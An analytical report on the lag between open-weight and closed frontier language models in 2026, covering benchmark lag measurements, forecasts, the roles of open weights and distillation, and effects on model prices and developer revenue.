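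Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 showed no lag on one cybersecurity benchmark. According to Axios, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It finished behind both on ExploitBench, which also requires a model to turn a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is the better guide to cyber skills in general, because it combines several tests and Epoch AI was not selling the model.

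### From 64 days to 93 without a new model

Raschka's figures for late 2026 are the most recent and the simplest to check. They give each open model's lag on the Progress Index on the day its weights came out.

| Open model | Weights released | Closed frontier had reached that score by | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview) | 130 days |
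| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 (GPT-5.5) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 175 days |

Raschka names the closed model only for the last two rows. The others are models that OpenAI released on the dates the lags imply.

On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, with a score of 337, but its lag had grown to 93 days. Nothing about the model had changed. The lag on any day is

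lag = today's date − the date a closed model first reached the best open score

and the second date stays at 1 September until a better open model appears. Every day without one therefore adds a day to the lag. By 3 December 29 days had passed since the release, and 64 + 29 = 93.

The lag drops as soon as a better open model comes out. Kimi K3 started 95 days behind. If no other open model had overtaken it, its lag would have reached 194 days by 3 November, then fallen to 64 the next day. Release-day lags are the low points of this cycle. Epoch AI's daily average also includes the days between releases, which is one reason not to read Raschka's 64 days as an improvement on Epoch AI's four months.

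The lag also depends on which release date is used. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot launched the model as a paid service on 23 October, 12 days before publishing the weights. Using that date, the lag at launch was only 52 days. The date the weights were published is right for measuring what outsiders can download and build on, but the paid launch is the fairer measure of how far behind Moonshot itself was.

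scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a trend line through each group's best models and measure the distance between the lines. A lag measured this way does not jump with each release. Its weakness is that it depends on the kind of line and can hide a real change of pace, so an unusually good model barely shows up until several more have followed it.

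### Chinese and American open models

Amazon's Ergo led the American open models on 3 December with a score of 323. It was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly three months further than the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind.

The 84 days are the time between Anthropic's launches of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Lags measured this way can start only on a closed model's release date, so a few points on the index can change them by weeks. The difference looks smaller in points. Ergo was 14 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 31 points behind the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

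### Old scores and today's best

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag depends only on when a closed model reached 337, so Fable 5.2's score did not affect it. If Fable 5.2 had scored 500, the lag would still have been 93 days.

The gap between open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index can change quickly. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, quotes the company's forecast that the gap between the best open and closed models would shrink from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 55 at its October launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Six weeks later, on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, almost the same gap as before the release.

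Kimi K3 had a similar reception in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. It also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages. A week later, British and American government testers published a joint evaluation of its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, the best models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

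Kimi K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, which came out a month earlier and averaged 11 steps. Kimi K3 could complete the whole attack, but not reliably. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match an early leader of each. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview in the reasoning era and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the current era of agents. They conclude that the time halves with each era. Three eras are weak evidence for a rule, and the result depends on which leader is chosen. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests. The measure also leaves out today's best models, since OpenAI and Anthropic had released better ones by the time open models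 matched either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the same authors' combined score, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

### Models that the leaders have not released

All these measurements count from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, but its developer has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They also assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5's release. Counted from that date, Ergo's lag at release would have been 289 days instead of 175.

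That comparison is unfair to Amazon, which also had Ergo for some time before publishing it. The leaders are further ahead than public releases show only if closed developers wait longer than open ones to release their models, or never release their best ones. Both are likely, since the leaders do more safety testing and sometimes keep a model for themselves, but nobody outside these companies can measure the difference. The lag between public releases is the right measure for a business choosing a model, but it probably understates the distance between the developers.

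### Forecasts that open models would fall behind

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted human-level AI by about 2027. He thought open models were "pretty good" but would soon fall behind, with "far more divergence" between closed and open models, because frontier companies made nearly all the progress in methods and had stopped publishing it.

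Broad indexes do not show the predicted widening of the gap. Epoch AI put the average gap at 3.5 months for 2023 to 2025 and four months for early 2026, and Raschka's release-day lags show no steady rise. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard that borrows the essay's title, marks the prediction "Wrong". Under its criteria, the question would reopen if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row, or if open models were proven to owe most of their ability to distillation and distillation was then effectively blocked.

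One reader of the scorecard objected that open models were still far behind and that investors were clearly betting on closed companies keeping their advantage. The author conceded that closed models could keep a valuable lead even if open ones didn't fade. The WeirdML team's finding that the gap grew from January 2025 also gives Aschenbrenner some support. But even with a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, open models are far from irrelevant.

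### A forecast that the gap would close on 3 December 2026

Dborin (2026) made the opposite forecast in *Prediction* in June, partly as a joke. Dborin plotted open models' lag on the Intelligence Index and extended a straight line through its decline since the summer of 2024. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin did not trust the result and repeated the exercise on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag barely changed, staying just under five months. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most other lags grew somewhat. The headline index had made progress that was mostly in coding look like a general catch-up.

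On 3 December itself, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. This does not quite settle whether the forecast failed, because Raschka used the Progress Index, while Dborin's line came from the Intelligence Index, whose tests change from version to version. But the forecast also failed on the Intelligence Index. The only model ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro there in October was Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, so by early December the lag was between two and three months. The outcome fell between Dborin's two answers. A straight line through a shrinking lag was always likely to mislead, because it eventually falls below zero, which would make sense only if open models took the lead.

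### AI 2027 and the missing open models

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a race between a few closed developers that ends in superintelligence. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* objects that the scenario uses the words "open source" once and never mentions open models. Using Epoch AI's old estimate that open models trail closed ones by a year, it argues that any frightening ability a closed model has in early 2028 would be available to the public, without safeguards, by early 2029.

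Kokotajlo replied that the team had given this some thought but he was not confident. He imagined that a minor developer might publish an equivalent of the leaders' February 2027 model in 2028. By then, he thought, the leading companies and governments would have far more capable systems, which could detect or contain whatever people did with it.

So far, open models have stayed closer to the leaders than either side of that exchange assumed, which strengthens the case for including them. Kokotajlo's reply depends more on the speed of progress than on the length of the lag. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month lag puts an open model about 5 points behind. If progress became four times as fast, the same lag would put it 19 points behind.

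## How much of the narrow gap open weights explain

A short lag between open and closed models doesn't show that open weights made it short, because a company with enough talent and computing power could train and publish a model three months behind the frontier without relying on anyone else's weights. To measure the effect of open weights, we would have to estimate how far behind the trailing companies would be if nobody had published weights since 2023 but companies had still written papers, sold API access and hired one another's staff.

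In that world there would be no open models to measure, so the comparison has to use each developer's best model, open or closed:

effect of open weights = lag without published weights − lag with them

If Moonshot AI is three months behind the leaders and would have been five months behind without open weights, then open weights saved it two months. But nobody can observe how far behind it would have been. It also can't be calculated from what a free base model would otherwise cost, because companies would have adapted. Some that built on free models would have trained their own, as Cursor eventually did.

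Leaders can learn from open models too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a technique narrows the gap only if it helps companies with little computing power much more than those with a lot. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a published method makes all three twice as efficient, the ratio stays the same.

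### Why the effect could be large

A free base model saves a small company most of the cost of its first competitive model. Other benefits build up across the field. When a volunteer speeds up vLLM, every open model with a compatible design runs faster, and any developer can try a better way to fine-tune Qwen once an academic finds it. Developers also test training methods on each other's models, as DeepSeek did when it compared two methods on a Qwen base.

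AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a stronger version of this claim, which its author heard from others. In this version, DeepSeek supplies a base model near the frontier, and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap with post-training. Some of the people who made the claim called this a more efficient way of copying homework than distillation. If they are right, most of China's leading models depend on DeepSeek's pretraining, and the other companies would fall much further behind without its weights.

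### Why it could be small

The leading Chinese models don't fit that account. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all report pretraining their own base models, and Epoch AI has estimated how much computation it took to train several of them. The last column gives the models' scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
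| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, updated | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Zhipu's GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and those for the open models are firmer because their developers publish sizes and token counts.

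Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot each used more computation than the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Their models also have different dimensions from V3. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion, so Moonshot can't simply have continued training V3. These companies made little use of the finished pretraining, which is the most valuable part of published weights.

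The remaining benefits are indirect, such as shared tools, test benches and free teacher models. These help, but a company that can pretrain a trillion-parameter model could have managed without most of them.

### Designs, recipes and weights

Developers of open-weight models have borrowed a great deal from one another, mostly through papers. The first DeepSeek and Qwen models closely followed the architecture of Meta's LLaMA. Two years later, both Western and Chinese developers were copying DeepSeek.

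| Later model | What its developer took | Source | Were the weights necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Qwen and DeepSeek models (2023) | General layout | LLaMA | No |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Latent attention and mixture-of-experts layout | DeepSeek-V3 | No |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | Much the same layout | DeepSeek-V3 | No |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Sparse attention, a cheaper way to handle long documents | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No |
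| Composer 2 (2026) | The trained model | Kimi K2.5 | Yes |
| Inkling (2026) | Training material | Kimi | No, but they made it easier |

Moonshot modified the DeepSeek-V3 design it copied and drew on work from outside DeepSeek. Kimi K2 has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, where V3 has 256, and half as many attention heads, the units that relate tokens to one another. Moonshot trained it with a version of Muon, an algorithm for adjusting weights that the researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators had published in 2024. Zhipu then used Muon for GLM-4.5.

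If DeepSeek had published its reports but kept its weights private, Moonshot could still have built Kimi K2, but at greater risk. Because the weights are public, anyone can download V3 and check that the design performs as the report describes before spending millions of dollars on a similar one. Outsiders had also already written software to run V3, and it needed only small changes to run Kimi K2. These two advantages probably saved Moonshot some experiments and some weeks of work. A ban on publishing weights would have left most of this exchange intact if it still allowed detailed papers.

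### Distillation from closed models

American companies prefer another explanation for the narrow gap, which is that Chinese developers trained on the outputs of closed models without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, soon after R1 came out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, made the same accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported much larger numbers.

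| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |
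| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 |

On 8 September, three American security agencies also accused China of distilling American models, which they considered central to the Chinese companies' strategy (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). The next day, China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere distil, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

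The ministry's reply doesn't address the fake accounts, and Anthropic gives detailed evidence that large campaigns took place. The campaigns' effect on the resulting models is much less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector. Anthropic wrote in February that the three companies' advances depended "in significant part" on American models, but the claim also supports the tighter chip controls Anthropic wants.

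### How much distillation helps

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* converted the February exchange counts into tokens. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to improve post-training noticeably, since the American model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable fine-tuning data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. Interconnects concluded that distillation was useful but not crucial, partly because a teacher model's outputs sometimes make a student model worse, and finding out why takes research. It reached this conclusion before the September figures, which put DeepSeek's count for two weeks at 80 times its earlier total.

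Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers reached scores in graduate-level science that would otherwise have needed several times as much pretraining, and the saving in mathematics was far larger. Olmo 3, whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. From this limited evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold difference in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If that factor is four, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would perform as if it had 40%.

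*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a sceptical essay whose author's own company also distils, argues that examples borrowed from another model only get a model started. It attributes the large gains to reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, where another model's answers are of little use, and notes that DeepSeek's R1-Zero managed without borrowed examples. If American companies cut off access, Chinese companies could pay human experts to write the examples, as American companies already do. According to the essay, the hard part is building varied practice tasks and graders that a model can't fool.

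But a closed model can help with the hard part too. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, supply solutions and judge answers, and that Alibaba used it to help build its reinforcement-learning environments. Using a strong model this way saves engineers time even if the model being trained never imitates its answers. The essay is persuasive about imitation, but less so about access to frontier models in general.

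Anthropic has also measured how much a teacher model's reasoning helps a student model. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The same model trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, which is 8.6 points lower. We can't calculate the total benefit of distillation from these two scores without the student's score before training.

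ByteDance offers something close to a natural experiment on distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade researchers to distil rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, adds that several smaller companies on Anthropic's list have since overtaken it. ByteDance is richer than they are and has access to more chips, so its slower progress is some evidence that distillation matters. But ByteDance is only one company, and the account of the ban comes from a single news outlet. ByteDance has also kept its main models closed and may have prioritized cheap consumer products over benchmark scores.

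Interconnect argued that independent start-ups distil because they lack user data, while companies with large businesses of their own need to distil much less. Contrary to what this argument would have predicted, Anthropic later accused Alibaba, which has plenty of user data, of the largest distillation campaign it had ever measured.

Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because open models had already come close before these campaigns. The American agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, but Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model that summer. Meta had a computing budget that Chinese start-ups lacked, so distillation may still explain how the start-ups kept up with less computing power.

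Distillation and open weights also reinforce each other. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how capabilities allegedly extracted from closed American models pass into Chinese open weights and then into Western products. Thinking Machines Lab could lawfully learn from Kimi when it built Inkling, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models' outputs. If Moonshot learned from Claude, publishing Kimi passed part of what it learned on to companies that never broke Anthropic's rules. Because the two causes overlap in this way, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the narrow gap and expect the total to be 100.

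### Papers, people and independent discovery

Developers can sometimes catch up without open weights or another model's outputs to train on. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. After one runner broke it, others knew it was possible and made the effort.

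A company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need time to train a model with it; Epoch AI uses three months as an example. Open models lag by hardly more than that on broad indexes, so their developers either copy almost immediately or were already working on the same ideas. The lag is longer on private tests, which makes ordinary copying a more plausible explanation there.

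Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs. Two of Mistral's founders had worked on LLaMA, and the company had a competitive model within months. But researchers also move to the leaders, which pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Hiring is therefore probably a better explanation for how quickly some start-ups got going than for why the gap has stayed small for years.

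Chinese developers have also made discoveries. In written testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan said distillation improves models only to a limited extent and pointed to published Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise. Examples include DeepSeek's latent attention and its GRPO training method. China has the people to continue this work. In a sample of authors from the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis cited by EconoTimes. But where authors work is only a rough guide to where the best ideas come from. Epoch AI thinks most of the biggest ones, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power.

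MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. If open weights and papers provided a complete recipe, the companies could skip most of those experiments.

### What happened when Meta stopped

Meta published no new flagship weights between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark Open in October 2026. If other open developers had depended on Llama, their progress should have slowed.

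By one measure, open models have been catching up faster. In Cloutier and colleagues' tests of early language models, no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. DeepSeek and Moonshot closed the next two gaps, each in about half the time of the one before. Epoch AI's index is weak evidence against this trend, since the gap in points seems to have widened over the same period.

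The test is also weaker than it looks because laggards still had several other open models after Meta stopped. Qwen had replaced Llama as the usual base for new derivatives months earlier, and DeepSeek had published V3 and R1. The laggards' progress shows only that they could do without Llama, not open weights in general.

### Whether closed laggards kept up

xAI provides a cleaner test. It started in 2023, and there is no public sign that it built Grok on another company's weights. Two years later Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, a hair above the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI moved ahead again with GPT-5 a month later, but xAI had shown that a newcomer could reach the frontier without an open base.

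By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Grok 4 took about seven and a half times as much computation as GPT-5. Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B-A22B finished 1.6 points behind Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the computation. Tuning for benchmarks may have inflated Qwen's score, and xAI was probably inefficient, but such a large difference in computation means Alibaba was making up for scarce chips in some other way, possibly through distillation, good engineering or shared research.

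The way GPT-4's long lead ended also suggests that most of the fall in the leader's margin over its nearest rivals would have happened without open weights. Anthropic overtook GPT-4 with a closed model, and Google later reached the top with another. As far as anyone knows, neither model was built on a published base. Meta's closed Muse Spark is weaker evidence, because Meta admits that it learned from other companies' open models.

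### Whether weaker developers gained more

If open weights matter, they should help weaker developers catch up with the best open model more than they help the best open model catch up with the closed frontier. The record fits this. Chinese developers caught up with other open developers around the time of Llama 3.1, while the lag between the best open and closed models shows no clear downward trend.

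At the end of 2025, the best models from the open developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu were within two points of one another on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was almost eight points above the highest of them. Shared designs and free models would produce this pattern, but so would four companies with similar budgets, all short of advanced chips, learning from the same American models and preparing for the same benchmarks.

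A reasonable guess is that without published weights, the leading Chinese developers would have been delayed by weeks or a few months, because they would still have had their pretraining, their papers and their access to closed models. Firms such as Cursor would have lost far more, since many could not have paid for a competitive base model when they started. Open weights probably had almost no effect on Anthropic's, Google's and xAI's own models.

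### Data that would settle it

Developers could answer much of the question from their private records, which show which open models a company tested, how much of its training data came from other models, and which experiments it skipped because someone else had published the result. A developer could also measure the benefit with a controlled experiment. It would train the same model twice, once with everything available from open releases and once with only papers and its own data, then compare how much computation each version needed to reach the same score on private tests. Nobody has reported doing this near the frontier, where it would cost millions of dollars.

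Two policy changes may provide evidence more easily. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest from Claude by around 90% to 99%. If distillation from Claude mattered a lot, the companies that Anthropic accused should lose ground during 2027 and ByteDance should not. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro eleven days after the announcement, too soon to show any effect. The results will also be hard to interpret if distillers switch to other American models, which 许 reports Anthropic has warned about.

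China's draft export rules could isolate the effect of open weights if Beijing blocked the release of strong models' weights but still allowed foreign access through an API. If foreign developers then fell further behind while Chinese developers kept pace, the difference between the two groups would be the best available estimate of how much published weights help lagging developers.

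## Effects on the leaders' prices, revenue and release decisions

A company with the best model on the market can still lose control over what it charges for its other models. Customers who need only capabilities that were new four months ago can get them from an open model, so a short lead mainly protects the price of the newest model.

### Free weights and the cost of running them

The developer of a closed model has to charge enough to cover training and staff as well as computing. Anyone with enough GPUs can sell access to an open model without having paid to train it. If a hosting company's rivals charge $4 for work that costs $1 in computing, it can charge $2 and take their customers. Competition therefore pushes the price of an open model towards the cost of running it.

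A licence that binds large hosts, like Kimi K3's, can slow this down. K3 is also expensive by Chinese standards. *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) lists K3's July price as $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill. That month, three models tied at 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Luna's price in the table comes from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and the cost of an index task comes from *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

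| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Average cost of one index task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | More than $0.26 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | $4.25 | $0.26 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | $6.00 | $0.21 |

GLM-5.2's output tokens cost 27% less than Luna's, but Luna cost less per task, presumably because it used fewer tokens. On 30 July OpenAI cut Luna's output price to $1.20, which made the closed model cheaper per output token as well. If competition from open models contributed to that cut, Luna's customers benefited from open models even if they never used them.

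Open models had a clearer price advantage at the top of the range. On 1 September, a Mozilla report put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the same index at 60% of the price, and two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30%. Those percentages match K3's price of $15, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 5 and $50 for Fable 5. Mozilla's chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, but it also lists reasons to pay more for closed models. On professional tasks graded by experts, Fable 5 was 92 rating points ahead of K3, which means graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a very long document, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

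Some of the lowest prices may not last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the cheapest offers don't cover the cost of serving customers and that lenders are funding the difference. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level, the first increase that Mozilla recorded for an open model. Other companies also host DeepSeek's weights, so their costs limit how far it can raise prices.

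### The market fall of January 2025

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%. The company lost $589 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reports that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and that Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%.

*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) explains that R1 made investors doubt whether the recent investment in AI infrastructure, such as chips and data centres, had been necessary. This was a different concern from OpenAI losing customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies with no public share price to fall.

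Open weights alone can't explain the fall, either. R1 was cheap, Chinese and unexpectedly good, and a closed model with those qualities might also have frightened investors. DeepSeek had published V3's weights a month earlier without a comparable reaction. Cloutier and colleagues note that AI infrastructure shares soon recovered, and they think hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work.

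### Most of the tokens, little of the money

In 2026, open models took over much of the traffic on services that let customers choose among many models. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports figures from Vercel, whose gateway connects software companies to AI models. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) reports figures from OpenRouter, and *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports figures from the data company Databricks.

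| Service | Earlier open-weight share of tokens | Later share of tokens | Later share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Under 10% (December 2025) | 56% (August 2026) | 14% |
| OpenRouter | 32% (January 2026) | 70% (October 2026) | 28% |
| Databricks | 7.3% (July 2026) | 30.9% (November 2026) | – |

Vercel's figure had passed 70% by its October report, according to heise online (2026). Vercel's customers, like OpenRouter's, probably switch models more readily than most. Databricks's data come from thousands of large organisations but cover only models it hosts. Hosting volumes have grown too. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that the hosting company Fireworks AI was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume may have risen since.

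The shares of spending are much smaller because closed tokens cost 7.8 times as much on Vercel in August. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the average price per token there fell 23.2% that month. Switching alone could account for this. If an open token costs 1 and a closed one 7.8, the average price with July's 36% open share is

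0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 7.8 ≈ 5.35

and with August's 56% it is 3.99, which is 25% lower.

Much of the open models' traffic may be work that nobody would have bought at closed-model prices. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1% to 17% in May, while Anthropic's share of spending rose from 61% to 65%. On OpenRouter, the average closed token cost 4.3 times as much as an open one in January and 6.2 times as much in October, because open-token prices fell faster than closed-token prices.

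These figures also miss some of the business that closed companies have lost. For example, a marketplace would count Cursor's Composer as a closed model, even though it is built on the open-weight model Kimi. Cursor, which sells Composer, estimated that building a web browser entirely with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would cost a little over $10,000, while dividing the work between Composer and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost $1,339.

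### Price cuts at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% three weeks after the model's public launch. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the lower prices to efficiency. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna* lists the gains as 20% lower serving costs and over 15% better efficiency in generating tokens. If the two combine fully, the cost falls to

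0.80 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70

of its earlier level. That would justify cutting Luna's output price from $6 to about $4.20, but OpenAI cut it to $1.20.

Competition probably explains much of the rest of Luna's price cut. OpenAI cut the price of its middle model, Terra, by only 20% and did not change the price of its flagship, Sol, so the deepest cut went to Luna, whose customers could most easily switch to an open model. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from Chinese open models. But a cheap closed model could have caused the same cut. Meta had begun selling Muse Spark 1.1 on the day Luna became public, and Zuckerberg had complained that other companies' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins".

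The more expensive models became cheaper later, as Woolf's timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Earlier output price | New output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 | $1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $20, for three months |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, successor to GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | $10 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, successor to Opus 5 | $25 | $20 |

OpenAI and Anthropic announced the September prices on the same day, and Woolf thinks the two companies were responding to each other. Anthropic also said that Opus 5.5 took less computing power to run. Open models could hardly replace the best closed ones in September, so the case that they influenced these prices is weaker than with Luna.

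Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open models can limit what the leaders charge without winning market share. A large customer can ask for a discount because it could switch to an open model, then keep using Claude once it gets the discount.

### Revenue over the same period

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus attributes about $600 million in lost revenue between the two quarters to lower prices on new models and contractual discounts. If customers had bought just as much without those reductions, revenue would have risen by about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion, so the reductions lowered growth by roughly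 a tenth.

Patience reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's sales multiplied by twelve) was nearer $50 billion than the widely reported $70 billion. In December Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

Neither Anthropic's growth nor OpenAI's stall shows whether open models hurt the leaders. Anthropic might have grown faster or charged more without them. OpenAI may have lost customers to Anthropic, which had just grown 47% in a quarter while facing the same open models. OpenAI had also halved the price of its main model in September, so it would have needed to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same amount from it.

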